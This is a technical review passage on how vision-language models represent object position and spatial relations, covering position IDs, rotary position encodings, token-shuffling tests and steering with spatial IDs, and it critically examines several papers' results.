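Campbell and colleagues found that VLMs make more binding errors when objects share features. To look for the cause, Assouel and colleagues compared two kinds of scene. In a high-entropy scene with nine objects, every object has its own colour and shape. In a low-entropy scene, the nine objects are all the combinations of three colours and three shapes, so each object shares its colour with two others and its shape with two more.

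Position was less clearly represented in the low-entropy scenes, both at the words describing the listed objects and at the last token. The preprint does not establish why. One possible cause is the misdirected attention that Haputhanthri and colleagues measured. Suppose a head at the words "red square" adds 2 to an object's attention score for each matching feature, and treat each object as one token. With nine distinct objects, the red square gets 87% of the weight. With nine objects made from three colours and three shapes, it gets 62%, and most of the rest goes to other red objects and other squares. The head would then copy a mixture of several position IDs, and the ID selection heads would have to use that mixture to find the missing object.

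The researchers ran a rescue experiment to test whether weak position IDs cause the errors. For each place in the grid, they averaged a model's internal vectors over high-entropy scenes with the missing object in that place. They then inserted this average while the model processed a low-entropy scene with the missing object in the same place. In the preprint, they replaced Qwen2-VL's whole last-token vector at layer 18. The conference version reports the experiment in an appendix, using four other models and patching only the ID selection heads.

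| Model | High entropy | Low entropy | Low entropy with patch | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B, 3×3 grid (preprint) | 99% | 89% | 94% | 50% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, 4×4 grid (preprint) | 79% | 59% | 70% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 91.2% | 69.0% | 80.1% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 89.9% | 51.2% | 62.3% | 29% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 75.0% | 41.2% | 51.6% | 31% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 70.3% | 27.5% | 32.1% | 11% |

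The patch helped every model, which is causal evidence that poor position IDs contribute to binding errors. But the paper's claim that errors "can be traced directly" to these mechanisms is stronger than the table supports, because between 45% and 89% of the gap remained even though the inserted vector encodes the correct place. Imprecision in the inserted IDs may explain some of the remaining gap, as the researchers suggest for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The rest could come from later steps, for instance if the feature retrieval heads also attend to objects that share a feature with the target.

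### Drawn lines and symbols

If models find objects by location, marking locations in the image might help them. An earlier method, VISER, added horizontal lines to the image and a prompt telling the model to scan it row by row, which reduced binding errors and improved counting and visual search. Hasani, Izadi and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Grounding IDs*, tried to explain why. They divided images of 15 coloured shapes into four rows with three lines, labelled the rows with the symbols &, #, $ and @, and included the same symbols in the prompt.

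With these marks, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's attention was more concentrated within rows. When describing an object in the @ row, for example, it attended more to image tokens from that row. In layers 22–27, the vectors for words and their corresponding objects also became more similar. Hasani and colleagues conclude that the model gives everything in a row a shared vector, which they call a Grounding ID.

They tested this with simpler images that had one object in each of four labelled rows, and asked questions such as "What is in row @?" They copied the vectors of two objects from a second image into the first and exchanged their rows, so that the object from row @ of the second image ended up next to &. The model answered every question correctly before the swap. Afterwards, in 98% of cases it named the object that had been next to the symbol in the second image, and in 2% the object now next to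 it. The object's vectors apparently included its label. In the model's intermediate predictions, this preference emerged in layers 20–27, about where Qwen2-VL retrieves features.

The copied vectors would also contain the object's position ID from the second image. The swap can therefore distinguish a Grounding ID from a position ID only if the symbols label different rows in the two images. If @ marks the bottom row in both, a model could use the symbol to find the bottom row and then look for the object whose vector encodes "bottom".

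Models that process video with sound seem to use a similar scheme. *Who Says What* (Jung, Jang and Chung, 2026) studied four such models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, on videos in which four animals in the four corners of the screen each say the name of a country. To complete "Japan is said by the", a model first retrieves when "Japan" was spoken, then converts this into a place on the screen, and finally retrieves the animal at that place. Patching experiments supported each step.

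The models did poorly on this task, so Jung and colleagues put the other three answers in the prompt. A model could then find the last answer by elimination, but that can't explain all the results, because patching in a different speaking order changed which animal the model named. Without the extra answers, the models' vectors differed most from those from successful runs at the step that converts a time into a place, and patching in the correct IDs there improved accuracy. Drawing a box around whoever was speaking also helped, with no training. After fewer than 300 steps of training on videos with such boxes, accuracy on videos of conversations rose by 3.5 to 9.7%, depending on the model.

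### Several objects of the same class

When three parked cars differ in little besides colour and location, a model that confuses their locations should give one car the colour of another. *InstaBind-Lite* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measures this with 524 images, nearly all photographs, of three to six objects of one class. The questions ask, for example, what colour the leftmost car is, or what colour the car to the right of the red one is. The paper counts a wrong answer as misbinding if it matches another object in the group.

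Across all 9,580 questions, the misbinding rate averaged 19.8% for five open models and 7.6% for two commercial ones, Gemini-3.5-Flash and Qwen3-VL-Plus. About 81% of the misbound answers came from an object directly next to the target. Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that neighbouring objects compete.

Wrong answers chosen at random would also often be neighbours of the target. In a row of three, a randomly chosen wrong object is a neighbour two-thirds of the time, and 391 of the 529 groups have three objects. Over the whole benchmark, the rate would be about 60% if the questions covered all objects equally, and slightly higher for questions about what is left or right of something. The models do prefer neighbours, but the 81% figure greatly overstates how much. This preference is what one would expect from blurred position IDs, although Xu and colleagues did not examine the models'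 internal vectors.

They also cropped the images to the target object and asked for its colour directly:

| Model | Misbinding, full image | Misbinding, cropped image |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 34.3% | 15.2% |
| MiniCPM-V-2.6 | 21.8% | 11.2% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 20.6% | 15.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 14.6% | 12.7% |
| InternVL3-8B | 13.6% | 13.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 8.9% | 10.0% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 7.2% | 9.0% |

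A crop contains at most fragments of the other objects, so a model has little opportunity to confuse them. Many of the remaining "misbound" answers are probably misjudged colours that match a neighbour by chance, such as calling a dark blue car black when the next car is black. LLaVA-1.5 and MiniCPM-V clearly bind worse when the whole group is visible. For InternVL3 and the two commercial models, the benchmark gives little evidence of binding errors beyond the background rate measured on crops. That rate is only approximate, because cropping also changes an object's scale and removes context.

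Asking a model to list every object with its colour before answering reduced misbinding by 4.4 points in InternVL3 and 3.5 points in MiniCPM-V, but lowered LLaVA-1.5's accuracy by 22.6 points.

### What "symbolic" means here

Assouel and colleagues call these mechanisms symbolic because a position ID works like a variable in a computer program. One step writes the ID, and a later step uses it as an address to fetch whatever is stored there, regardless of what the object looks like. They compare this to visual indexing theory, a proposal in psychology that human vision also tracks objects with indices that don't depend on the objects' features.

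Vectors averaged over many colours and shapes redirect the model to another object, and vectors from one task work in another. This is good evidence for a signal that is separate from the objects' features and that later layers use. A sceptic could accept this and still say that the signal is only a location, and that transformers easily attend to locations. Their image tokens contain position information from the start, and the separation of queries, keys and values makes it natural to use one vector as a pointer to another. The researchers leave open how far the mechanism is due to this architecture, but reply that position embeddings alone don't group the patches of one object or produce the three kinds of heads.

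The similarity analysis can't settle whether the IDs are discrete symbols or points on a continuous map. In its position prediction, nearby places are more similar than distant ones, as on a map, and the researchers compared it with a prediction based on features, not one based on equally distinct indices. The relative coding in the Qwen models is better evidence for an index, because a plain location signal would not change when only the surrounding objects move. The transfer of a "first object" vector between photographs also supports an index. Neither finding is decisive. Relative coding was weaker in the LLaVA models, and the vector might transfer because a model tends to begin its lists in the same part of the image.

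Objects that occupy the same place, such as a logo on a shirt, would be a harder test because a location can't distinguish them, while an abstract index could. The coloured grids contain no such pairs.

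## How two-dimensional position is kept in a one-dimensional sequence of image tokens

An image patch has a row and a column, but a token in a language model's sequence has only one position. Information about the row and column can enter a VLM through the vision encoder's position codes and through the code the language model applies to the sequence it receives. The swaps by Assouel and colleagues suggest that image tokens' vectors already contain an object's location before the language model applies its rotary code.

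### Flattening the grid

LLaVA-1.5 reads its 24 by 24 grid like a page of text, left to right and then top to bottom. Counting from 0, the token at row $r$ and column $c$ gets the index

$$m = 24r + c$$

A patch is 1 step from its right-hand neighbour in the sequence but 24 steps from the patch directly below it. The last patch of one row and the first patch of the next are also 1 step apart, although they lie at opposite edges of the image. *C^2ROPE* (2026) describes the effect on columns as a loss of spatial locality. The red square from the earlier example, 6 patches wide and 6 high, becomes six runs of six tokens, with 18 other tokens between consecutive runs.

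A token's index still determines its position in the image if the width of the grid is known. The grid in LLaVA-1.5 is always 24 tokens wide, so token 100 is in row 4, column 4, counting from zero (100 = 24 × 4 + 4). Qwen2-VL accepts images of many sizes, so moving 24 tokens along the sequence could mean moving down one row in one image and two rows in another.

### Rotary encoding

Rotary position encoding (RoPE) rotates the queries and keys inside each attention head. It divides the $d$ entries of a query or key into pairs, and turns pair $i$ of the token at position $m$ by an angle $m\theta_i$:

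$$R_i(m) = \begin{pmatrix} \cos m\theta_i & -\sin m\theta_i \\ \sin m\theta_i & \cos m\theta_i \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \theta_i = b^{-2i/d}$$

Here $b$ is a constant, often 10,000, so the first pairs turn quickly from one token to the next and the last pairs turn very slowly. The attention score between a query at position $m$ and a key at position $n$ then depends on the positions only through their difference:

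$$\left(R(m)q\right)^{\top}\left(R(n)k\right) = q^{\top}R(n-m)\,k$$

In a flattened image, the difference in position between two patches is $24\Delta r + \Delta c$, where $\Delta r$ is the number of rows and $\Delta c$ the number of columns between them. For a pair of dimensions with $\theta_i = 0.1$, moving one patch to the right turns the key by 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees), and moving one patch down turns it by 2.4 radians (about 138 degrees). The patch 18 columns to the right and the patch one row down and 6 columns to the left both have a difference of 18. Every pair of dimensions therefore turns by the same angle for both patches, so the code is the same for these two directions.

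Matching patches in the same column is especially awkward because a head needs a pair whose rotation repeats every 24 tokens. In the language model of LLaVA-1.5-7B, where $d = 128$ and $b = 10{,}000$, the closest pair repeats about every 23 tokens. Its angle drifts by about 17 degrees per row, which is more than a full turn between the top and bottom of the image. A head could compensate by combining several pairs, but it would have to learn to do so.

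### Encodings with two axes

Qwen2-VL introduced multimodal rotary encoding (M-RoPE), which gives every token three indices, for time, height and width. As *Beyond Sequential Distance* (2026) sets out, it splits the entries of each query or key $x$ into three groups and rotates each group by its own index:

$$\text{M-RoPE}(x) = \left[\,R(t)\,x^{(t)},\; R(h)\,x^{(h)},\; R(w)\,x^{(w)}\right]$$

All tokens of one image have the same $t$, while $h$ and $w$ increase with the token's row and column. The two patches that had the same offset under RoPE now have offsets of (0, 0, 18) and (0, 1, −6) from the starting patch. A text token has the same value for $t$, $h$ and $w$, so M-RoPE is equivalent to RoPE on pure text.

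Suppose five text tokens with indices 0 to 4 come before a 24 by 24 image. The image tokens all get $t = 5$, with $h$ and $w$ running from 5 to 28. The next text token gets index 29, one more than the largest index so far. With a flattened index, it would get 581.

The original M-RoPE gave the fastest-rotating dimension pairs to time and different ranges of slower pairs to height and width. Fast pairs separate neighbouring positions well and slow pairs separate distant ones, so each axis lacked part of the range of speeds. The Qwen Team interleaved the three axes in Qwen3-VL, so each has both fast and slow pairs.

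Two-dimensional rotary encoding (2D-RoPE) applies the same idea without the time axis, and is common inside vision encoders. Half of the entries turn with the column and half with the row. Unified-IO, a model that *Decoupled Vision-Language System for Multimodal Understanding and Generation* (2026) describes, instead gives some attention heads the horizontal position and others the vertical one. Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL both use 2D-RoPE in their encoders, and Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reading Images Like Texts*, worked out how it represents left and right. For a single pair of entries and a horizontal difference of $\Delta c$ columns, the score is

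$$(q_0k_0 + q_1k_1)\cos(\Delta c\,\theta) + (q_1k_0 - q_0k_1)\sin(\Delta c\,\theta)$$

The cosine is the same whether the other object is to the left or the right, but the sine changes sign. A patch therefore takes in a different amount of the other object's value vector depending on its side. In the slowest pairs, the sine is only about 0.005 at a distance of 50 patches, so the rest of the score can easily outweigh it.

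Li and colleagues sped up the slow pairs in the encoder's position code without retraining the model. On photographs of one object to the left of, to the right of, in front of or behind another, accuracy rose from 53.2% to 58.3% in Qwen2-VL-2B and from 87.8% to 89.0% in Qwen2-VL-7B. The position code thus affects spatial answers, although the larger model had less room to improve.

LLaVA-NeXT uses a simpler method, row separators, adding a learned "newline" vector at the end of each row of image tokens. The index in a 24-column grid becomes $25r + c$, so vertical neighbours are still far apart and the rotary code still mixes rows with columns. But because the separators mark where each row ends, the width of the grid can be recovered in images of any size. None of the comparisons below include row separators.

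### How much a second axis helps

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Multimodal Positional Encoding in Vision–Language Models*, compared seven position codes by training the same model with each. They connected Qwen2.5-VL's frozen vision encoder to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 language model and trained on about 2 million examples. The table shows average scores for four of the codes. In the grounding tests, the model must give the coordinates of a box around the object a phrase describes.

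| Position code in the language model | Images | Video | Grounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RoPE, flattened index | 62.2 | 51.6 | 73.5 |
| M-RoPE | 61.9 | 51.5 | 73.7 |
| Circle-RoPE | 60.2 | 51.1 | 75.0 |
| Interleaved M-RoPE, rows and columns restarting for each image | 63.8 | 52.4 | 75.9 |

On average, plain RoPE did about as well as M-RoPE, even though it discards the grid, but the two differed widely on some tasks. M-RoPE scored 63.6% on questions about charts, against 56.8% for plain RoPE, but 53.0% on infographics, against 58.9%. The researchers' own position code scored best in the table. When they added its parts one at a time, giving image tokens a row and a column raised the grounding score by 0.9 points and the image average by 0.2. Restarting rows and columns for each image added about 1.5 and 0.8 points, respectively.

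A second axis may help only a little because the encoder's 2D-RoPE has already put each patch's location into the vectors, making a separate code in the language model less necessary. Changing the position indices of a trained model also makes little difference. *MODIX* (2026), which rescales them when the model runs, raised InternVL3.5-8B's score by 1.4 points on science questions and by 0.6 on charts.

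M-RoPE has a side effect. Because text tokens also have a height and a width, a question token's attention to a patch depends partly on where the patch is, even if the patch's content stays the same. *Circle-RoPE* (2025) tries to prevent this by placing the image tokens on a ring, at an equal distance from every text token. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Multimodal Rotary Positional Embedding in Vision-Language Models*, prove that no single set of coordinates can remove the effect and also keep the grid. For a text token $x$ and two patches $a$ and $b$ with positions $p$,

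$$R(p_b - p_a) = R(p_a - p_x)^{\top}\,R(p_b - p_x)$$

If both patches have the same rotation relative to the text token, the right-hand side is the identity matrix, so the patches have no rotation relative to each other and the code no longer represents the grid. Patches at equal distances from the text token can still have different rotations relative to it, because each axis rotates its own entries.

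To get around this, Liu and colleagues used one set of coordinates for attention between image tokens and another for attention from text to image. In their models, which had 2 and 4 billion parameters, a patch's position no longer affected how text tokens attended to it. The share of predicted boxes that almost exactly matched the correct one rose by 1.2 points at both sizes, so text tokens do not seem to need the spatial coordinates that M-RoPE gives them.

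### Shuffling the image tokens

A language model that depends on the order of its image tokens should do badly when they are shuffled. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Semantics* with LLaVA-1.5-7B, which uses the flattened index. They ran each image through the encoder and projector as usual, then randomly shuffled the resulting vectors before passing them to the language model.

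| Benchmark | Original order | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 (general questions) | 78.2% | 77.4% |
| POPE (whether an object is present) | 87.3% | 87.1% |
| GQA (compositional questions, some of them spatial) | 61.4% | 58.6% |
| CV-Bench 2D (counting and spatial relations) | 56.6% | 56.3% |

Qi and colleagues conclude that VLMs tend to treat an image as a "bag of tokens". In a second test, they averaged neighbouring tokens after the projector, reducing the count from 576 to 256, 64, 16 and finally 1, and trained a new model for each count. Even with a single token, scores on GQA, CV-Bench 2D and POPE fell by at most 8.5 points.

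They suggest that the models may rely mainly on what objects are present, or that the benchmarks may hardly test spatial detail. The compression test supports the second explanation more than the first. Each model had learned to work with the tokens it received, so its score shows how much detail the benchmarks require, not how the original model uses 576 tokens.

### Do large image vectors drown the position signal?

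Qi and colleagues trace the insensitivity to the length (norm) of the vectors. Across 5,000 images and captions, text tokens entered the language model with norms between about 0.3 and 1, and image tokens with norms between about 10 and 1,000. An attention score is a product of lengths and an angle:

$$s = \frac{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert k\rVert \cos\phi}{\sqrt{d}}$$

RoPE can change only the angle $\phi$. If image keys were 100 times longer than text keys, their scores could be 100 times larger, and image tokens would take nearly all the attention. Qi and colleagues argue that training prevents this by pushing the image scores down, which leaves image tokens with small attention weights. The effect of the angle on a token's weight $\alpha$ is proportional to the weight itself:

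$$\frac{\partial \alpha}{\partial \phi} = \alpha\left(\frac{\partial s}{\partial \phi} - \sum_k \alpha_k \frac{\partial s_k}{\partial \phi}\right)$$

With a small $\alpha$, a change of position therefore hardly changes how much the model attends to the token.

One weakness of this argument is that Llama-type language models, including the one in LLaVA-1.5, normalise every vector before computing queries and keys, so an image token's extra length at the input doesn't directly lengthen its key. The extra length may still matter, because an addition of ordinary size to the residual stream changes a long vector less than a short one. The early layers may therefore have little influence on image tokens.

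The other weak point is that the derivative describes a token's share of all attention. How the image tokens divide their part depends only on the differences between their scores. Even if they receive 10% of the attention in total, position could still determine whether one patch gets 9% or 0.1%.

To test the idea, Qi and colleagues rescaled the image vectors to the typical length of text vectors and retrained LLaVA-1.5. They also trained a version that added features from the encoder's intermediate layers, which contain more local detail than those from the last layer. Their synthetic test has 500 images, each with two to six shapes, and 3,000 questions, such as "What color is at the bottom of the image?" and "Is the circle below the square?"

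| Questions | LLaVA-1.5 | Rescaled | Rescaled, with intermediate layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place in the image, objects named by colour | 79.6% | 88.0% | 87.8% |
| Relative position, objects named by colour | 37.0% | 42.4% | 47.2% |
| Relative position, objects named by shape | 34.4% | 32.8% | 40.8% |
| All 3,000 synthetic questions | 56.6% | 59.3% | 64.8% |
| CV-Bench 2D | 56.6% | 59.9% | 58.7% |

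Rescaling alone gained 2.7 points on the synthetic questions, mostly on those about the colour at a given place. Results were mixed on questions about relative position, which the theory should explain best. Each category has 500 questions, so changes of two or three points may be noise. Adding the intermediate layers gained another 5.5 points, about twice the gain from rescaling, which suggests that the content of the encoder's vectors matters more than their length. On CV-Bench 2D, though, the version with intermediate layers did slightly worse than rescaling alone.

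### Changing the encoder

Alam, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *The Spatial Blindspot of Vision-Language Models*, trained LLaVA-1.5-7B with four encoders, each with and without 2D-RoPE in its attention. CLIP and SigLIP learned by matching images with captions. SigLIP2 added other training goals, such as predicting hidden parts of the image, and AIMv2 learned to generate image patches and text. The scores below are given first without 2D-RoPE, then with it.

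| Encoder | VSR (spatial relations) | CV-Bench 2D | CountBenchQA (counting) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 55.8 → 57.2 | 49.0 → 44.3 | 46.8 → 29.0 |
| SigLIP | 54.9 → 57.7 | 41.2 → 42.5 | 58.1 → 48.3 |
| SigLIP2 | 52.7 → 56.5 | 44.2 → 41.5 | 53.2 → 40.2 |
| AIMv2 | 56.2 → 60.3 | 46.6 → 43.2 | 73.9 → 71.9 |

2D-RoPE helped all four encoders on VSR and hurt all four on counting, including on a second benchmark, TallyQA. The gains on VSR are modest, given that guessing on its two-choice questions would score about 50%. Counting may have suffered because the encoders had already learned to attend using their original position codes, and adding a rotation disturbs this. Alam and colleagues conclude only that it matters where and how a model receives two-dimensional position.

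Changing the encoder had larger effects. Replacing CLIP with AIMv2 raised accuracy on CountBenchQA from 46.8% to 73.9%. According to the paper's text, AIMv2 also had the best CV-Bench 2D score among the LLaVA versions, but the paper's table shows a higher score for plain CLIP.

All these models were weak, which limits how far the results generalise. The version with CLIP scored 33% on GQA, whereas the copy of LLaVA-1.5 that Qi and colleagues tested scored 61%. Image size may account for some of the gap, since Alam and colleagues trained on images of 256 by 256 pixels and LLaVA-1.5 normally uses 336 by 336.

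### What a small loss under shuffling proves

Shuffling the tokens after the encoder changes their order but not their contents. Before its first layer, LLaVA-1.5's encoder adds a learned vector to each patch that marks its place in the grid. When Li and colleagues projected these vectors onto two dimensions, the rows and columns were clearly visible. If the encoder's output keeps this information, each shuffled token still encodes its original row and column, and the language model can work out the layout without using the order. A true bag of words has no such information. Li and colleagues also found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers about direction barely changed when they replaced one object's vectors with the other's. The next section covers stronger causal evidence that encoder vectors carry the layout.

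The benchmarks may also be insensitive to lost position information. Liu and colleagues tested this by removing position codes from Qwen3-VL's language model in two ways. The first left image tokens with no positions relative to one another. The second also gave them all the same position relative to the text, so the code contained nothing about the grid. The table compares the released 4-billion-parameter model, altered only at inference, with models they trained under each condition. A box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half the area the two cover together.

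| Qwen3-VL-4B | Position codes removed | Spatial benchmarks | Correct boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | None | 49.4 | 87.1% |
| Released model | Between image tokens | 47.0 | 16.3% |
| Released model | Between image tokens and from text to image | 47.2 | 16.4% |
| Newly trained | None | 38.0 | 86.4% |
| Newly trained | Between image tokens | 38.8 | 85.9% |
| Newly trained | Between image tokens and from text to image | 38.3 | 86.2% |

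Without its position codes, the released model lost most of its ability to draw boxes, but its average on four spatial benchmarks fell by only 2.4 points. Those benchmarks alone therefore understate how much the model uses its position codes. The shuffling test on LLaVA-1.5 used benchmarks of this kind and no grounding test, so its small losses don't rule out a similar dependence. Even on the benchmarks it used, the test supports conclusions only about the language model's index, not about whether the model has location information.

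The newly trained models drew boxes almost as well without any codes for grid position as with them, though somewhat less precisely. When a box needed 90% overlap to count as correct, accuracy fell from 28.0% to 23.9% without codes between image tokens, and to 26.2% without either kind. The released model depends on its code because it learned to use it, but a model trained without the code can get most of the same information elsewhere.

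The position information most likely comes from the encoder, but the language model could also get it from token order. Its tokens attend only backwards, so a token near the bottom of the image can draw on far more image tokens than one near the top. The models that Liu and colleagues trained could have used this difference, because their image tokens stayed in reading order. Shuffling those tokens would remove this cue and leave only what the encoder supplies.

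## Left and right: where spatial relations are encoded

A model that has each patch's location must still compare two objects' locations and turn the result into a word such as "left". Until recently, most models that connect images with text could hardly do this.

### What'sUp and the shortage of spatial captions

Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023), in *What's "up" with vision-language models?*, measured the problem with What'sUp, a benchmark of 820 photographs they took themselves, in 205 sets of four. Only the relation between the objects changes within a set, so one set shows a mug on, under, left of and right of the same table. In about half of the sets, one object is in front of, behind, left of or right of another on a black tabletop. For each photograph, a model chooses among four captions that differ only in the preposition. A model that always chooses the caption with the mug on the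 table, where mugs usually are, gets one photograph in four right.

They also built COCO-spatial, which has 2,687 COCO photographs with two opposite captions each. They tested 18 models, most of which score how well a caption fits an image, as CLIP does.

| | What'sUp | COCO-spatial |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% | 50% |
| CLIP (ViT-B/32) | 31.0% | 47.4% |
| BLIP, fine-tuned on visual questions | 47.8% | 62.0% |
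| X-VLM, fine-tuned on COCO | 42.1% | 71.0% |
| People | 100% | 97.3% |

X-VLM had the best average, which Kamath and colleagues attribute to its training on boxes drawn around objects. To explain why the others did so badly, they examined LAION-2B, the captioned images used to train an open version of CLIP. Only 0.2% of its captions contain a spatial preposition such as "under" or "left of". People tend to leave out relations that seem obvious or unimportant, and when they write "left", they may mean the viewer's left or that of a person in the picture. Contrastive training also rarely requires a model to use the preposition, just as it rarely requires binding.

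One test suggests that word frequency affects accuracy. "Background" occurs in 0.84% of the captions, about four times as often as all the spatial prepositions together. Two CLIP models trained on LAION data averaged 52% when they had to decide which object was "behind" the other, and 67% when the test captions described one object as "in the background" instead.

Training on more spatial captions did not solve the problem, though. Fine-tuning CLIP on 4 million LAION pairs with prepositions changed its scores by about two points at most. Fine-tuning on spatial captions from COCO and another dataset raised its COCO-spatial score to 64% but lowered its What'sUp score to 27%. When Kamath and colleagues added a wrong caption with the opposite preposition for every true one, the training loss stayed at about 5.0, compared with 0.01 without the wrong captions. They conclude that CLIP could narrow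 the choice to two captions but not decide between them. With the usual loss function, however, guessing between two captions gives a loss of only about 0.7, so that training run probably had other problems too.

CLIP's objective doesn't prevent a model from learning to tell left from right. In *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models Trained on Synthetic Spatial-Relation Data* (2026), CLIP-style models learned to do this from synthetic one-dimensional scenes and generalised to new pairs of objects. But web-scale training data still contains very little language about spatial relations, as *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) again found.

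Current models do much better on simple photographs. GPT-5 and the larger Qwen models scored close to perfect on What'sUp in *Lost in Space?* (2026), which calls basic two-dimensional relations "largely a solved problem". Models still make errors on harder tests such as *SpatialChain* (2026), whose test set favours complex examples. Claude 4.6 was right on 76% of its 314 "left of" examples and 83% of its 327 "right of" examples. Accuracy can also depend on the number of answer choices. In *Mechanistic Diagnostics of Spatial Lexical Bias* (2026), average accuracy across seven models fell as the number of relations to choose from rose from two to four, although Qwen3-VL-8B remained nearly perfect.

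### Spatial IDs on object words

Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, looked for the point at which information about location passes from the image to the text. Their first experiment, mirror swapping, runs a model on a photograph and on its mirror image with the same question, such as "Is the dog to the left or right of the cat?" At one layer, the researchers replace some of the vectors in the original run with those from the mirrored run. They measure the effect as

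$$\text{belief shift} = \frac{P_{\text{original}} - P_{\text{patched}}}{P_{\text{original}} - P_{\text{mirrored}}}$$

where each $P$ is the log probability of the answer that is correct for the original photograph. A value of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means the model answered as if it had seen the mirrored photograph.

Swapping the image tokens had a strong effect in early layers that faded later, while the effect of swapping all the text tokens grew in later layers. Swapping only the words for the two objects had an effect in a narrow band of middle layers. Kang and colleagues infer that the model stores each object's location in the vector for its name and then computes the relation from the text tokens.

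A control that changed the image's colours instead of mirroring it gave mostly noise, with values from about −20 to 20. Much of this noise may come from the formula. Recolouring hardly changes the answer to a left-right question, so the denominator is close to zero. If the denominator is 0.01, a patch that changes the log probability by only 0.1 gets a score of 10.

To isolate the location signal, Kang and colleagues pasted 3D objects into the cells of a 4 by 4 grid on random backgrounds, 86,400 images in all. Let $\phi(o; i,j)$ be the vector at the word for object $o$ when the object is in cell $(i,j)$. They subtract the average over all 16 cells, which removes what the word has in common wherever the object is, and then average over $N$ objects:

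$$\Delta(i,j) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{o}\left[\phi(o; i,j) - \bar{\phi}(o)\right]$$

A **spatial ID** is a vector for a location that should work for any object. In the middle layers, the 16 spatial IDs form an approximate 4 by 4 grid when projected onto a horizontal and a vertical direction. The vectors for the words "left" and "right" lie nearer the leftmost and rightmost IDs, respectively. In the reported checks, the two directions explain roughly half or more of the variance, so the grid is only part of the structure. In some models the two directions are highly correlated, which may cause those models to confuse horizontal and vertical.

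Kang and colleagues give a simple account of where spatial IDs come from. If a dog's image token is the sum of a content vector and a position vector, and the word "dog" attends mainly to that token, the word copies both. Averaging removes the content, which leaves

$$\Delta(i,j) \approx M\left(\psi(i,j) - \bar{\psi}\right)$$

where $\psi$ is the position code and $M$ is a matrix fixed by the model's weights. In three models, a linear map of rank 3 from position codes to spatial IDs explained 85 to 90% of the variance. This fits the account but doesn't establish the route, because two sets of vectors that both vary smoothly across the image can be related linearly for other reasons.

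### Steering with spatial IDs

The causal test adds the ID for one location to an object word and subtracts the ID for the mirrored location:

$$x_q \leftarrow x_q + \Delta(i,j) - \Delta(m-1-i,\,j)$$

Here $x_q$ is the vector at the object word, $i$ is the column and $m = 4$ is the number of columns. On 100 COCO photographs, IDs from the right of the grid made "right" more likely and IDs from the left made "left" more likely, whichever answer was correct. Kang and colleagues then chose the IDs most likely to reverse each answer on COCO-spatial, in 11 models with up to 14 billion parameters. The median model reversed its preference between "left" and "right" in about 64% of cases, compared with 29.5% for random vectors of the same length.

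The edits were large, with each ID five times as long as the word's own vector, which helps explain why noise alone reversed so many answers. The researchers also chose the three layers where the IDs worked best and measured the noise in those same layers, which favours the IDs. The result is good evidence that the model can use these directions, but the 64% doesn't measure how much it normally relies on them.

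Applying the same IDs to the words "left" and "right" in the question had a weaker effect than applying them to the object words. It reversed 48% of answers rather than 81% in the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, and 15% rather than 48% in LLaVA-13B. Location information is therefore concentrated on the object words, but some of it may spread to other words.

*Knowing Isn't Always Saying* (Wang and Xu, 2026) tested similar directions in ten models by asking which quarter of an image contains an object. Adding a direction at the object word changed answers only from the middle layers onward, although the direction was already available in early layers. The effects were smaller than those Kang and colleagues reported. At the best layer, adding the direction moved answers to the intended quarter more often than adding noise did, by 32.5 percentage points in Janus-Pro-7B, the most responsive model,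 and by 8.9 points in Qwen2.5-VL-32B.

Asking the models to "think step by step" reduced this immediate effect to almost nothing in eight of the ten. Asking them to describe the object's location restored the effect in all of them. Wang and Xu also found that applying the same direction at the last token of the prompt changed some models' answers, even where applying it at the object word had no effect. Location information can therefore reach the answer by more than one route, depending partly on the prompt.

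### Depth and failures in LLaVA

The two-dimensional grid of spatial IDs has no axis for depth, and LLaVA-1.5-7B seems to use height in the image as a substitute. When Kang and colleagues steered the model with IDs at different heights, those that made "above" more likely also made "in front" more likely and "behind" less likely. This direction is surprising, since objects higher in a photograph are usually farther away. The paper is also inconsistent on this point, because one passage about the word vectors pairs "above" with "behind", contrary to the steering results.

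Spatial IDs can also help to locate the source of an error. In LLaVA-1.5-7B and an 11-billion-parameter LLaMA model, wrong answers tended to occur when the IDs on the two object words put the objects in the wrong order, so the later text processing was using incorrect information. To find where the information went wrong, the researchers blurred either the object or other parts of the image. Blurring other parts tended to have more effect when LLaVA answered wrongly than when it answered correctly, which suggests that its encoder had failed to find the object. LLaMA showed no such difference, so its errors may arise when information passes from the image tokens to the words.

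Inserting the correct IDs at layer 1 raised LLaVA's accuracy on synthetic images by 13.4%, while LLaMA gained only about 1%. Inserting them in LLaVA's middle and later layers had little effect. This is hard to reconcile with the steering results, where the middle layers mattered most. Kang and colleagues call their diagnosis preliminary.

### Position strips in the image tokens

Cui and colleagues used probes to show that location is spread widely among the image tokens. They trained the probes to predict an object's place in a row of three, using only tokens that cover the objects. When they applied the probes to the rest of the image, the background tokens above and below each object got the same label as the object. The predictions formed vertical strips, or horizontal ones when the objects were in a column.

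The strips form at different depths in different encoders. Gemma-3-4b's encoder adds a learned position vector to each patch at the start, and its strips are present before the first attention layer. Qwen2-VL-7B's encoder supplies position only through rotary codes inside attention. Probes on this encoder performed at chance at layer 0, and strips formed over the next five to ten layers.

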